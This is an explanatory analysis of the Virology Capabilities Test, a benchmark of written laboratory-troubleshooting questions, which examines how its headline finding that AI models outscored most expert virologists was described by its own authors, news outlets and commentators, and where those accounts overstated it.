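# How the Press and Policymakers Have Reported That AI Outperforms Virologists

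## What the virology test measured and what it found

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a set of written questions about laboratory work with viruses. SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, and the Center for AI Safety, which studies risks from advanced AI, released it in April 2025. They wanted to know how much practical help a virologist could get from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. SecureBio's public summary of the study, *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, reports that the best-scoring model, OpenAI's o3, outperformed 94 percent of the expert virologists who answered the same questions.

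The finding soon spread beyond researchers. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), a summary of SecureBio's year, records coverage in *Time*, repeated references at a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing on AI and biology, and citations of SecureBio's tests in safety documents from all the leading AI developers. Every retelling leaves out details of the study, and some omissions change its meaning. Identifying those requires a fairly close look at the questions, the marking and the comparison behind the 94 percent figure.

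The VCT is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI models. It covers dual-use methods, which are useful for beneficial research but can also be misused. A lab growing a virus to develop a vaccine runs into many of the same practical problems as someone who intends harm, so advice that helps one could help the other.

### Who wrote the questions

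Many older biology benchmarks test recall of academic facts. SecureBio wanted to test tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people seldom write down and that newcomers usually learn from colleagues. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) distinguish somatic tacit knowledge, the physical skill that comes from doing a procedure by hand, from other kinds. A written question cannot test this physical skill, but it can test know-how that a virologist can put into words or recognize in a photograph.

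SecureBio recruited virologists to write questions of this sort, by email and in conversations at the annual meeting of the American Society of Virology. Each had at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was just under six years. The 68 experts who contributed wrote more than 500 questions based on their own lab work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, and neither writer nor reviewer knew who the other was. Non-experts also tried the questions with the help of web search, and SecureBio removed the ones they could answer. That left 322 questions.

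This filter affects what the scores mean because it removes the problems that an outsider can look up and keeps the awkward, obscure ones. A virologist who scores badly on such a set may still be very good at the job, just as a good doctor may do poorly on a collection of other doctors' strangest cases.

SecureBio also deliberately limited the questions to virology methods with dual-use potential and other methods close to them. It left out general molecular and cell biology, along with a small portion of virology that it judged excessively hazardous. The remaining methods are standard techniques that researchers use every day. A VCT score therefore gives some evidence of danger, because the potential for misuse guided the choice of topics, but the test omits the most worrying material. SecureBio wrote that the VCT does not measure hazardousness as such.

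### What a question looks like

Of the 322 questions, 221 include an image and 101 are text only. The images matter because troubleshooting, which here means working out why an experiment failed and how to fix it, often begins with someone looking at a dish of cells and deciding that something looks wrong.

In a conference talk, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, SecureBio's Bryce Cai said that the model usually gets a scenario from a virology lab, with the necessary information, and has to say which factors the researcher should change and which are irrelevant. In an invented and deliberately mundane example, a student replaces the liquid on a dish of healthy, uninfected cells, and the next morning half of the cells have come loose. The respondent gets a photograph of the floating cells, a few lines of text describing what the student did, and six statements about the cause, including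 that the new liquid was too cold, that the student poured it too hard, and that somebody had left the room lights on. The respondent has to select every true statement and no false ones.

The expert scores on the VCT come from a version in which respondents select every true statement, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a later study that used the same benchmark. Each question offers four to ten statements, and models answer in the same format. Respondents can also answer the questions in open-ended form.

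Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which contains results on a newer version of the test, states that a response earns credit only if the selected statements match the correct ones exactly. Accuracy is the number of exact matches divided by the number of questions. If three of the six statements about the floating cells are true, a respondent who selects only two of them gets no credit, and neither does one who selects all three plus a false one.

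Expert virologists scored 22 percent on the VCT, far better than guessing would produce. A question with four statements has 16 possible selections, so a guesser would get it right about 6 percent of the time. With ten statements there are 1,024 possible selections, and the chance falls to about one in a thousand. Readers who hear only that the test is "multiple choice" could easily conclude that the virologists did worse than chance, because guessing succeeds 25 percent of the time on an ordinary question with four options.

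All-or-nothing marking can also widen the gap in scores between models and people, turning a moderate difference in judgment into a doubling of the score. A respondent who judges each statement correctly 78 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get every statement right on about 22 percent of six-statement questions. At 87 percent accuracy per statement, that share rises to about 43 percent. These numbers are only an illustration, because real errors are not independent and the questions vary in length. Zhang and colleagues also used a more lenient measure, which counts how many selections one would have to add or remove to reach the right answer.

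### The scores of April 2025

An expert baseline is the score of human specialists on the same benchmark. SecureBio gave each virologist only those of the 322 questions that matched their declared specialties. In *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), an AI Frontiers commentary that appeared alongside the study, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott write that the experts had not helped write or review the questions they answered. Zhang and colleagues report that experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and help from colleagues.

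The table gives the results from SecureBio's summary.

| Who answered | Questions | Correct | Experts outperformed on matched subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists (average) | Each expert's tailored subset | 22.1% | n/a |
| OpenAI o3 | Whole test | 43.8% | 94% |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | Whole test | 37.6% | 81% |
| Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Whole test | 33.6% | 75% |

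Gemini 1.5 Pro, the first model to beat the median virologist on the test, came out in February 2024, more than a year before the study measured its performance.

The scores of 43.8 percent for o3 and 22.1 percent for the experts come from different sets of questions, so they don't show that o3 did twice as well. The 43.8 percent covers the whole test, and the 22.1 percent is an average over many subsets tailored to the experts' specialties. Some topics may have harder questions than others, and experts may have clustered in some topics, so o3's score on the questions the experts saw could be higher or lower than 43.8 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52* compared the two scores directly, calling o3's "significantly greater than the human expert average of 22.1%". Its next sentence gave a better comparison, because o3 and each expert answered the same questions. On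 subsets within the experts' own specialties, o3 outperformed 94 percent of them.

### What "94 percent of experts" means

Suppose a virologist's declared specialties match 20 of the questions. She gets 5 of them exactly right, or 25 percent, and the model gets 8 of the same 20 right, or 40 percent. The model has outperformed her, but it has also failed on 12 questions, perhaps including two that she answered correctly.

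If the exercise is repeated with 50 virologists, each given a different set of 20 questions, and the model outscores 47 of them, it has outperformed 94 percent of experts. Its own accuracy across all the sets might still be around 40 percent. The 94 percent is the share of virologists the model outscored, and it doesn't show how many questions the model answered correctly or how large its lead was. If each of those 47 virologists had answered 5 questions correctly and the model had answered 6 each time, the figure would still be 94 percent, even though the model had answered 14 of the 20 questions wrong.

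SecureBio's summary does not state how many virologists took part in the baseline, so the percentage cannot be converted into a head count from the summary alone. Two other figures are easy to mistake for that number: SecureBio's 68 question contributors and the 57 virologists who, according to AI Frontiers, helped develop the benchmark. Both count people who worked on the test, so taking 94 percent of either would be meaningless. The commentary also placed o3 in the 95th percentile, one point higher than SecureBio's figure, without explaining the difference, which is too small to affect anything that follows.

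The size of the subsets matters more, because a score on a handful of questions depends heavily on luck. SecureBio has noted that its experts often answer only part of an evaluation. When it ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a sister benchmark, World Class Biology, in April 2026, the model beat every expert except one, who had answered two questions. The VCT's percentile figures also come from comparing a model with each expert individually, so a claim that a model beats most experts is safer than one that relies on the exact percentage.

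### Why experts often miss the answer key

SecureBio described every VCT scenario as a few virologists' consensus on the right way to solve a problem, and the answers were not each tested by experiment. An expert score of 22.1 percent therefore means that a virologist working alone, on topics they chose, exactly matched that consensus a little more than one time in five.

SecureBio attributed the models' advantage to their having absorbed the field's collective view from their training text, while any one person carries only part of it. This is plausible and fits how labs work. The virologist who wrote the summary recalled that getting unstuck during a PhD often meant asking several colleagues, each with years of practice in some variation of a technique. The baseline rules forbade experts from consulting colleagues, and a lone expert with a web browser is easier to outscore than a working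 lab. *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025), from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, records a $37,000 grant to measure this difference by studying how a group of experts performs on the VCT when its members work together.

Labs differ in their practices, so an expert may be marked wrong for choosing a fix that works well where they trained. The answer key may also contain some errors. SecureBio saw a few consistent cases in which models disagreed with the experts' answers, which prompted it to think about how to measure progress once expert knowledge is no longer a reliable standard.

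Experts and models are graded against the same answer key, so random mistakes in it would lower both scores and are unlikely to explain the models' lead. But if the key systematically favors the view that dominates published papers and online forums, models that learned from those sources have an advantage in matching it, and that advantage may not fully carry over to getting a difficult experiment to work. The scores alone are not enough to determine whether this effect exists or how large it is.

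### Other biology benchmarks, and the scores since

*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) supports the VCT result. Justen ran 27 models from the major developers, released between November 2022 and April 2025, ten times on each of eight biology benchmarks. On the text-only part of the VCT, the best score rose more than fourfold over that period, and by the end o3 performed twice as well as expert virologists. Justen was also one of the VCT paper's nine authors, so the study is better read as a wider survey by someone close to the test than as an outside check on it.

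The other seven benchmarks vary a good deal in what they demand. Some, such as the biology questions in MMLU, a general knowledge exam for AI models, and in WMDP, a set of questions on hazardous knowledge, are close to textbook quizzes. Others come from LAB-Bench, a collection built around research tasks. Justen's summary of the preprint, also titled *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, reported that top models had passed the expert baseline on three of the hardest benchmarks without any tools. These were the text-only VCT, the biology part of GPQA (graduate-level science questions designed to resist web search), and CloningScenarios, a LAB-Bench set on multi-step work with DNA.

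The summary also includes a useful way to scale scores, which divides the model's lead over the experts in percentage points by the gap between expert accuracy and 100 percent. Zero means the model matches the experts, and one means a perfect score. If experts score 22 percent and a model scores 44 percent, the result is 0.28. That model could be described as "twice as good as experts" or as a little over a quarter of the way from expert accuracy to a perfect score.

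Justen found that scores on several benchmarks, including PubMedQA, which tests reading of biomedical abstracts, had flattened well below 100 percent. This suggested that the tests were saturated, meaning that they no longer registered improvement in models, and that some of the official answers were wrong. Justen also cautions that most benchmarks of this kind measure what models know rather than what they can do.

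Scores on the VCT have kept rising. In SecureBio's April 2026 assessment, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0 percent on the full set of 322 questions, higher than every expert who had taken the test. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done that before. Outscoring every expert did not require a high score, since GPT-5.5 still got nearly half of the questions wrong.

A revised version of the test, VCT-V2, dates from July 24, 2026. It has 279 questions, of which 172 need an image and 107 do not. That is 49 fewer image questions and six more text-only ones than in the original, so the revision involved more than deleting questions. Reflection AI, which builds open-weight models (ones that anyone can download and run), used the 107 text-only questions to compare its model Beam with 12 other open models. GLM-5.2 scored highest at 56.4 percent, while Inkling 1T scored 55.5 percent and Beam 52 percent.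 The expert reference score on the text-only questions was 21.1 percent.

By late 2026, even freely downloadable models were scoring more than twice the expert average on the text questions. The 43.8 and 52.0 percent scores come from the original test, which included images, while the 56.4 percent score comes from a shorter, revised test without them. Reporting a rise from 43.8 to 56.4 percent would therefore mix results from two different tests.

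### Four checks on a restatement

A restatement is a later document's wording of a study's result. A restatement of the VCT finding can omit many details and still be accurate, but what a reader concludes from it depends on four pieces of information. Each can be given in a sentence or less. A headline rarely has room for more than one, so it is fairer to judge the whole document than the headline alone.

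1. Does the document give the question format? Readers should learn that the models answered written questions about laboratory problems, many of them with an image. "AI outperforms virologists" leaves open whether the contest involved an exam, a diagnosis or a month at the bench. The details of the marking rule are optional, unless the document quotes raw scores. In that case some hint that the marking was harsh keeps 22 percent from looking like incompetence.

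2. Does it give the comparison made? The 94 percent refers to individual virologists, each of whom worked without colleagues or AI on questions from their own specialties. "Scored 94 percent" is an error. "Scored 43.8 percent against the experts' 22.1 percent" uses real numbers but hides the fact that they come from different sets of questions. A document can also go wrong by understatement, for instance by implying that the experts had to answer questions outside their fields.

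3. Does it make clear that the study tested answers and not laboratory work? Nobody in the study entered a wet lab, a laboratory where people handle cells, chemicals and biological samples. Cai pointed to a further limit, that the VCT covers only single-turn exchanges: one question, one reply, with no chance to try the advice and come back. The study also did not measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with a stated alternative, usually the internet alone. Researchers have to test that separately, by giving the model to people, as Zhang and colleagues did when they found that novices answered more VCT questions correctly with models than without.

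4. Does it give the limits on what follows about weapons? The designers left out the most hazardous material, and troubleshooting advice is one ingredient among many in any real project. Ho and Berg observed that such tests are lopsided as evidence: a poor score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a high score is ambiguous. They nonetheless considered the VCT more informative about real-world risk than the other widely used biology benchmarks, so a document that waves the result away fails this check as surely as one that treats it as proof of a weapons capability. SecureBio's own leaders were still calling the matter unsettled in February 2026, when Mueller and Donoughe wrote that how benchmark performance translates into real-world risk "remains an open question".

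## How the study's own authors described the result

In late April 2025 the two organizations behind the VCT published three accounts of it for general readers. SecureBio posted an article on its blog, the Center for AI Safety led an issue of its newsletter with *An Expert Virology Benchmark*, and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, wrote a commentary with Laura Hiscott for AI Frontiers. The three accounts described the models' abilities differently. SecureBio wrote of expert-level virology "assistance", the center of practical virology "knowledge", and Hendrycks and Hiscott of expert-level "skills" that AIs are "disseminating". A model can offer assistance and, loosely speaking, have knowledge, but disseminating skills means that people have acquired them, and the study did not test whether anyone had.

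The dates don't fit a chain in which each writer stretched the previous one's wording, because the most cautious of the three accounts, SecureBio's article, came out last. SecureBio's blog index dates it April 23, a day after the AI Frontiers commentary and too late to shape the first headlines. *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025), an entry in the OECD's log of AI incidents, puts the press coverage at April 22, and *Time* had exclusive early access to the study for Chow's story, *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*. None of the three accounts cites a news story, so the differences in wording come from the researchers and their colleagues, not from reporters.

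### From assistance to knowledge

Jasper Götting, the virologist who wrote SecureBio's article, cautioned that the VCT "does not measure hazardousness per se." He did not mean this as reassurance, and added that troubleshooting advice applies equally well to harmless methods and to those that would be most worrying in the wrong hands. The article does not contain the word "weapon," but Götting did recommend that public models withhold expert guidance on the methods best suited to causing mass harm.

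Götting also addressed the objection that anyone who can ask a detailed question about a failed virology experiment must already know a good deal of virology, so the models may only help people who hardly need it. "To some degree, this is correct", he replied. But he said that beginners can use tutorials, manuals and the AI models themselves to get far enough to become stuck, and that the VCT covers the problems on which virologists expect people to fail without experienced guidance.

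The VCT tests only one part of that answer. Its scores show that models handle sticking points well once somebody has described them. The study did not test whether tutorials and chatbots can get a beginner that far. The experts who wrote the questions also did some of the beginner's work by deciding which details mattered and which photograph to include. A student with a dish of floating cells might not realize that anything was wrong, or might not think to mention how forcefully they added the liquid. Götting left the wider question open, announcing that SecureBio and others would soon study whether AI help improves experiments in actual labs.

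Parts of Götting's article are less precise. The subheading "AIs Began Exceeding Human Virologists in February…2024" would fail all four checks on its own. Near the end, he wrote that a first-year student can now describe a failed experiment, show an image and get guidance comparable to a senior colleague's. The scores give that claim some support where an expert has described the problem and one reply is enough, but nobody had measured how well first-year students describe their failures. The colleague Götting recalled from his PhD also looked through lab notebooks and talked over the next steps, which is a longer exchange than one question and one answer.

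The article also reports that, after the benchmark was finished, SecureBio asked some of the participating virologists whether a language model that matched their own performance would make them more productive. Almost all of them expected large gains, but all of them said they did not currently use language models in their work. Götting rightly called this evidence anecdotal, since he did not give the number of respondents and they were predicting the benefits of tools they did not use. Still, it suggests that in early 2025 AI advice had not yet had much effect in these virologists' labs, a finding that could easily have changed the tone of the coverage.

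The Center for AI Safety wrote its newsletter for readers with no technical background, and its claim gets firmer as the item goes on. The summary at the top limits the result to performance "in a new benchmark". In the first paragraph, the results "suggest that AI has surpassed human experts" in practical virology knowledge. Three paragraphs later, the Center writes that most leading models "have already surpassed human experts in specialized virology knowledge", without mentioning a benchmark or using the word "suggest". The scores follow immediately, so an attentive reader can find the basis for the claim, but that context is lost if the sentence is quoted alone.

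"Knowledge" is a more defensible word than "skills" because a written test can at least measure knowledge. But a model can outscore virologists on such a narrow, filtered set of questions without knowing more virology than they do. The center's policy advice was also broader than Götting's. He wanted public models to withhold guidance on particular methods, while the center's newsletter said that public systems should not have "highly dual-use virology capabilities" at all, and that researchers whose institutions have suitable safety procedures should have access to them.

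### From knowledge to weapons

The subheading of Hendrycks and Hiscott's AI Frontiers article states that new research shows models outperforming scientists at troubleshooting, "lowering barriers to the development of biological weapons". The claim about troubleshooting is a fair summary of the study, but the claim about weapons is an inference that the grammar makes look like a finding. Further down, they wrote, "We have now demonstrated that LLMs amplify biorisk." Ten months later, Mueller and Donoughe still regarded the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk as an open question.

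Hendrycks and Hiscott stated the assumption they needed to get from test scores to biorisk. Because the questions are practical and specific, they considered a VCT score "a reasonable proxy of genuinely useful virological ability", which would serve a malicious user as well as a legitimate one. They supported this with other benchmarks. On WMDP, which tests hazardous theoretical knowledge, OpenAI's o1 scored around 87 percent against an expert baseline of 60. On ProtocolQA, which covers common lab protocols, o3 scored 78 percent and experts 79. On BioLP-bench, a harder test of lab protocols, o4-mini scored 34 percent and experts 38.

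The models did slightly worse than the experts on both general lab tests, a detail missing from the authors' conclusion that all the results pointed the same way. Hendrycks and Hiscott acknowledged that WMDP's focus on theory leaves doubts about practical use, and thought that the VCT appeared to settle them. The VCT only reduces those doubts, because although a written question about lab work is closer to lab work than a question about theory is, someone still has to apply the answer successfully in the lab.

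They made their boldest claim in a heading: "Publicly available virologist LLMs increase biorisk by orders of magnitude." They argued that the risk of a biological attack depends on how many people have access to the necessary skills, whether those people intend to use them, and how much harm a weapon could do. They said the risk has been low until now because only a few hundred virologists from top programs had the skills, and those virologists had no wish to start a pandemic. They wrote that the probability of a deliberate release rises by orders of magnitude "if these skills are available to hundreds of millions of people" through language models.

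The heading is an unconditional statement in the present tense, but the argument below it is conditional. Suppose that 300 virologists have the skills today and 300 million people use chatbots. If every user gained a top virologist's abilities, the number of capable people would rise about a millionfold, or by six orders of magnitude. If one user in 10,000 did, it would rise about a hundredfold, which would still justify the phrase, provided that the newcomers were at least as likely as virologists to want to cause harm. If no user did, it would not rise at all. The VCT doesn't estimate what fraction of users would gain these abilities, because nobody in the study learned anything from a model. The later discussion of weapons risk considers whether the argument holds without such an estimate.

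Hendrycks and Hiscott conceded that no freely available model could yet create and release a lethal virus on its own for a user with no expertise. This rules out only the extreme case, in which the model does everything. Most of the dispute is about people with some training who follow a model's advice. On that question they conceded nothing, writing that chatbots "are already amplifying" the risk.

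The AI Frontiers website labels the piece "Guest Commentary". Opinion writers may go beyond the evidence, but the label could mislead readers about how closely the authors were connected to the study and the magazine. An author note in the email edition identifies Hendrycks as the magazine's editor-in-chief and as the founder and director of the Center for AI Safety, which funds the magazine. The commentary also describes the testing in the first person ("we then tested several widely available LLMs"), so a journalist or a legislator's aide could reasonably take it for the research team's own reading of its result.

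### Where the accounts disagree on facts

Götting counts 68 contributing experts, while Hendrycks and Hiscott count 57. Both may be right, since the lower number could refer to the people whose questions made the final set. Neither account explains the difference, and anyone quoting either number should also say who was counted.

The center's newsletter and SecureBio's article both give 94 percent for o3, so the one-point disagreement with the 95th-percentile figure is not between the two organizations. A different way of counting percentiles does not seem to explain it either, since Götting and the AI Frontiers commentary both put Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the 75th. The commentary also reports that GPT-4o outperformed 53 percent of experts and Gemini 1.5 Pro 67 percent, and that o1 was in the 89th percentile. Not all leading models were far ahead of virologists, since GPT-4o was only slightly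 better than the median expert.

AI Frontiers describes 322 "multiple-choice questions", SecureBio says people can answer the questions in open-ended or multiple-choice form, and the newsletter doesn't specify the answer format. "Multiple-choice" is correct for the version the experts took. Ho and Berg, writing from outside both organizations, likewise listed the VCT among closed-ended tests that a computer can grade.

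Two statements in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter are more doubtful. The first is that "PhD-level virologists" created and checked the questions. SecureBio's minimum for contributors was low enough for a student early in a PhD to meet, so the phrase may not fit all of them. The second is that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added new safeguards to its systems because of the paper. Chow reported only that xAI had published a framework in February that acknowledged the paper and signaled that the company would "potentially utilize" certain safeguards in future versions of its model Grok.

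### The four checks applied

| Check | SecureBio | Center for AI Safety | AI Frontiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question format | Mostly: describes the questions, but not the strict marking behind the 22.1% | Partly: mentions questions with images, but no answer format or marking | Yes |
| Comparison made | Mostly: matched specialties, but not that experts worked alone | Partly: contrasts raw scores first, then gives the matched result | Mostly: adds that experts had not written or reviewed their questions, but not that they worked alone |
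| Answers, not lab work | Yes: lab studies still to come | No: never stated | No: models outperform experts "in troubleshooting practical work in wet labs" |
| Limits on weapons inferences | Yes | No: neither claims a weapons capability nor gives a limit | Barely: only the concession about models acting alone |

The AI Frontiers commentary does well on the first two checks and badly on the other two. It uses percentiles throughout, so it avoids quoting 22.1 percent without the marking rule. A fact-checker who compared its figures with the study would find almost nothing to correct, because the problem is in how it draws its conclusion from them.

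All three accounts omit the rule that kept the experts from consulting colleagues. The omission is surprising in Götting's article, where he compared a model's knowledge to conversations with hundreds of specialists.

SecureBio has not always kept to Götting's wording, either. In 2026 its executive director, Ben Mueller, called the VCT the "gold standard" for assessing how well models can "assist with dangerous virology" compared with experts. His remarks appeared in the same post as Donoughe's *When AI outgrows our best scientists*. The phrase "dangerous virology" is defensible, given how the designers chose the topics, but readers who hadn't seen Götting's explanation would probably think the questions were about making dangerous viruses.

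### What research on press releases can add

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) looked for the source of this kind of drift in health news, which people commonly blame on journalists. They collected 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities in 2011, along with the journal articles behind them and 668 resulting news stories. Coders graded the strength of the claims in each document. A press release or news story counted as exaggerated if its claim was stronger than the journal article's, for instance if "drinking wine is associated with" a disease became "drinking wine increases" the risk.

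| Kind of exaggeration | Share of press releases | Share of news when the release exaggerated | Share of news when it did not | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Claims about humans from non-human studies | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of exaggerated news in the two situations. For causal claims, 81 percent corresponds to odds of about 4.3 to 1, and 18 percent to odds of about 0.22 to 1. The first is roughly 20 times the second.

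Sumner and colleagues also found no clear sign that exaggeration increased news coverage. Among press releases that made causal claims from correlations, 57 percent of the exaggerated ones got coverage, compared with 50 percent of the others, a difference that chance could explain. They found no evidence that caveats discouraged reporters. They held the scientists largely responsible for the exaggeration, because universities seldom issue a press release without the researchers' approval.

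The main pattern has held up fairly well. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the work with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015. News stories exaggerated causal claims 82 percent of the time when the press release had done so and 16 percent when it had not. For claims about humans, the figures were 72 and 9 percent. The link disappeared for advice, which is hard to code. For example, a press officer who adds a sensible warning against eating too much chocolate counts as exaggerating if the journal article lacks one. Bratton and colleagues also described a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were about 1.5 times as likely to get coverage, so the finding that exaggeration doesn't increase coverage is less secure.

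For the VCT, this research is a good reason to read the researchers' own publicity before blaming a reporter. Ben Goldacre, a doctor who writes about bad science, went further in a commentary covered in the Science Media Centre's *Bad media releases to blame for media’s exaggerated reporting of health findings*. He argued that press releases should count as part of the scientific publication and that authors should answer for exaggerated claims in them. By that standard, the newsletter and commentary about the VCT are part of the study's published record. The closest parallel in the data is the step from animals to people, because a writer can apply a result from written questions to lab work in much the same way as a result from mice to patients.

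The parallel has limits. Sumner and colleagues studied British health research, and none of the VCT accounts is a university press release. Their study was also correlational, so, as they acknowledged, a strong journal article could have led the press office and the reporter to the same overstatement independently. They measured exaggeration against the journal article without judging whether the stronger claim was true. The VCT paper recommended treating expert-level troubleshooting of highly dual-use methods as a dual-use technology, so a news story that repeated this would not count as exaggerated under Sumner's method. Reporters could also get strong wording by calling the researchers. Chow interviewed Hendrycks and SecureBio's Seth Donoughe, so a phrase that *Time* shares with the commentary may have come from an interview rather than from the commentary.

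## Headlines, news stories and opinion pieces

*Time* had the study before any other outlet, and later coverage borrowed quotations and sometimes whole sentences from Andrew Chow's story. His opening line resembles one in the AI Frontiers commentary of the same day. Chow wrote that, according to the study, models now outperform PhD-level virologists "in problem-solving in wet labs". This could mean that the problems came from wet labs, which is true, or that the models solved them there, which is false. Chow then defined "wet lab", which helps readers new to the term but also makes the false reading more likely.

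### What Time got right

Most of the factual reporting is sound. Chow gave the correct scores for o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the virologists, and he included the easily omitted detail that the virologists scored 22.1 percent on questions in their "declared areas of expertise". He didn't mention the all-or-nothing marking, but he did call the test extremely difficult, which gave readers some reason not to conclude that virologists are bad at virology.

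He also had Donoughe describe a typical question. A researcher explains which virus they have been growing, in which cells, under what conditions and for how long, then says what went wrong and asks, "Can you tell me what is the most likely problem?" Readers who get that far in the story know that the models were answering questions. The example is a little easier than the scored test, in which the experts had to pick every true statement from a list rather than give a single diagnosis.

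The 94 percent figure doesn't appear in the story, so an outlet that printed it must have found it somewhere other than *Time*. Chow wrote that "virtually every AI model outperformed PhD-level virologists", even in the virologists' own fields. This is reasonable as a statement about average scores, since even the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the expert average, with 26.9 percent. But a hurried reader could think the models beat virtually every virologist, when GPT-4o outscored little more than half of them.

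### Where the story overstates the study

Halfway down, Chow explained what was new about the study. He wrote that no major study had previously analyzed AI models' "ability to actually conduct virology lab work", which wrongly implies that this one had. He then quoted Donoughe, who described the more modest aim of finding out whether models could "offer detailed practical assistance", such as interpreting images or passing on what people usually learn from experienced colleagues. Chow did not point out that this quotation corrects the impression left by his previous sentence.

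The error recurs in the discussion of risks and benefits, where Chow wrote that the implications are massive if models are "as capable in wet lab settings as the study finds". The cautious "if" suggests the finding might be wrong, but the study made no finding about capability in wet lab settings. The researchers' arithmetic was fine, so a skeptical reader who checked it would not find the problem.

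Chow wrote in his own voice that bad-faith actors "can now" have AI models walk them through creating viruses, without the training that access to a maximum-security laboratory usually requires. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, instead predicted that many more people with much less training "will be able to manage and manipulate viruses". He may be right, but the VCT didn't test whether people can act on a model's advice.

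Inglesby also told Chow that models could help scientists in countries without this kind of skill do useful daily work on local diseases. That hope and the fear of misuse both depend on chatbot advice making up for missing training, and if it can't, the benefit and the danger are both smaller. The story presents both possibilities but doesn't mention that nobody had yet tested whether the advice can do this.

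Chow quoted two people involved in the research, Donoughe and Hendrycks, and one outside expert, Inglesby. All three were worried, and nobody in the story questioned whether good answers lead to successful experiments. A virologist who wasn't involved in the study might have raised that doubt.

### Two headlines, a photograph and a print edition

The story has appeared online as both "AI Bests Virus Experts", which doesn't specify the kind of contest, and "AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab", which wrongly places it in the lab. It is unclear which headline came first, and therefore whether an editor introduced the mistake or removed it. The "Outsmarts" version appears on the copy on *Time*'s partner site and on a brief from the security news site OODA Loop, which reproduced Chow's opening paragraph almost word for word.

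The article's photograph shows the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the Chinese laboratory at the center of the argument over whether COVID-19 began with a lab accident. The institute had no role in the study, and Chow never mentions it in the text. The photograph primes readers to think of a pandemic and a suspected leak before they read about a written test, though a picture editor may just have wanted a virology lab that people would recognize.

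In the issue of May 12, *Time* printed the story under a better headline, *New Lab Partner*. A lab partner helps somebody else with an experiment, which is close to the "assistance" in the title of SecureBio's own article. Chow's opening is otherwise nearly identical in print and still describes the models as solving problems "in wet labs". But the bioweapons that non-experts could create, which were "deadly" online, became "catastrophic" in print. This is a stronger claim, since a deadly weapon might kill one person, while a catastrophic one suggests mass casualties. The VCT results had not changed in the three weeks between the two versions and could not have supported either adjective.

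### Retellings in 2025

The technology site eWeek covered the study on April 25, in Kelvene Requiroso's *AI Surpasses Virologists in Lab Tasks, Sparking Bioweapon Safety Concerns* (2025). Requiroso repeated the headline's mistake in the opening sentence, describing AI as outperforming expert virologists "in specialized laboratory tasks". In the next paragraph, Requiroso introduced a benchmark that assesses knowledge and described its 322 questions. Readers who stopped after the first sentence would think that AI had handled samples, when it had taken a test.

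Requiroso told readers more about the comparison than Chow did. He reported that the experts had internet access and that o3 outperformed 94 percent of them on questions specific to their expertise. He credited *Time* for his quotations from Hendrycks, but he evidently also looked at the study, because he quoted it and gave results that Chow had left out.

He also made some smaller mistakes. He divided the questions into four categories: important, difficult, validated and multimodal. But every question went through the same review and filtering, so "validated" and "difficult" describe the whole test. His example of a model that surpassed most virologists was GPT-4o, which only just did. He listed DeepSeek-R1 second, with 38.6 percent, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. R1 cannot process images, so its score presumably covers only the text questions and doesn't belong in the same ranking. He also wrote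 that AI "sped up the process", although the study compared accuracy, not speed.

Further down, Requiroso undercuts his headline by writing that AI virologist chatbots that could perform tasks independently would be "even riskier". If models had already surpassed virologists in lab tasks, that danger would already exist, and he would not have needed to describe it as hypothetical.

The French technology site SiteGeek gave the correct percentages but described the test incorrectly. It reported that AI had achieved 43.8 percent accuracy in analyzing and predicting the behavior of viruses, against 22.1 percent for human experts. Predicting how a virus will behave might mean forecasting the next variant or the course of an outbreak, but the VCT has no questions of that kind.

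Short restatements can still be accurate. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, has a title as imprecise as many of the headlines, but its opening paragraph states that o3 outperformed 94 percent of virologists "when compared directly on question subsets within the experts' specialties". Those ten quoted words give a general reader nearly everything they need to know about the comparison. Ho and Berg quoted the expert average, 22.1 percent, to illustrate how hard the questions are, which is safer than using it to grade the virologists.

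By July, *Time* was covering a forecast of pandemic risk, and its restatement of the VCT result now included amateurs. Billy Perrigo's *In the Loop* (2025) described chatbots' ability to give "accurate troubleshooting advice to amateur biologists" who are trying to make a weapon. The VCT compared models with experts, not amateurs, and a model that gets 43.8 percent of questions exactly right often gives advice that is at least partly wrong.

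### The 94 percent figure a year later

The most prominent restatement of 2026 appeared in Gabriel J.X. Dance's New York Times investigation, *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*. Most of the article consists of transcripts from more than a dozen chatbot conversations that scientists had shared with the newspaper, some of them from testing that AI companies had paid for. The VCT is not the subject of the headline and appears, unnamed, well into the text as supporting research. Dance described a study of leading chatbots' answers to difficult questions about a range of laboratory protocols, and wrote that "ChatGPT outperformed 94% of expert virologists."

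Dance described the format clearly and accurately, but the comparison omits that each virologist answered questions from their own specialties, a detail that would have made the result more impressive. Dance also wrote that the results "shocked the field", without saying who was shocked.

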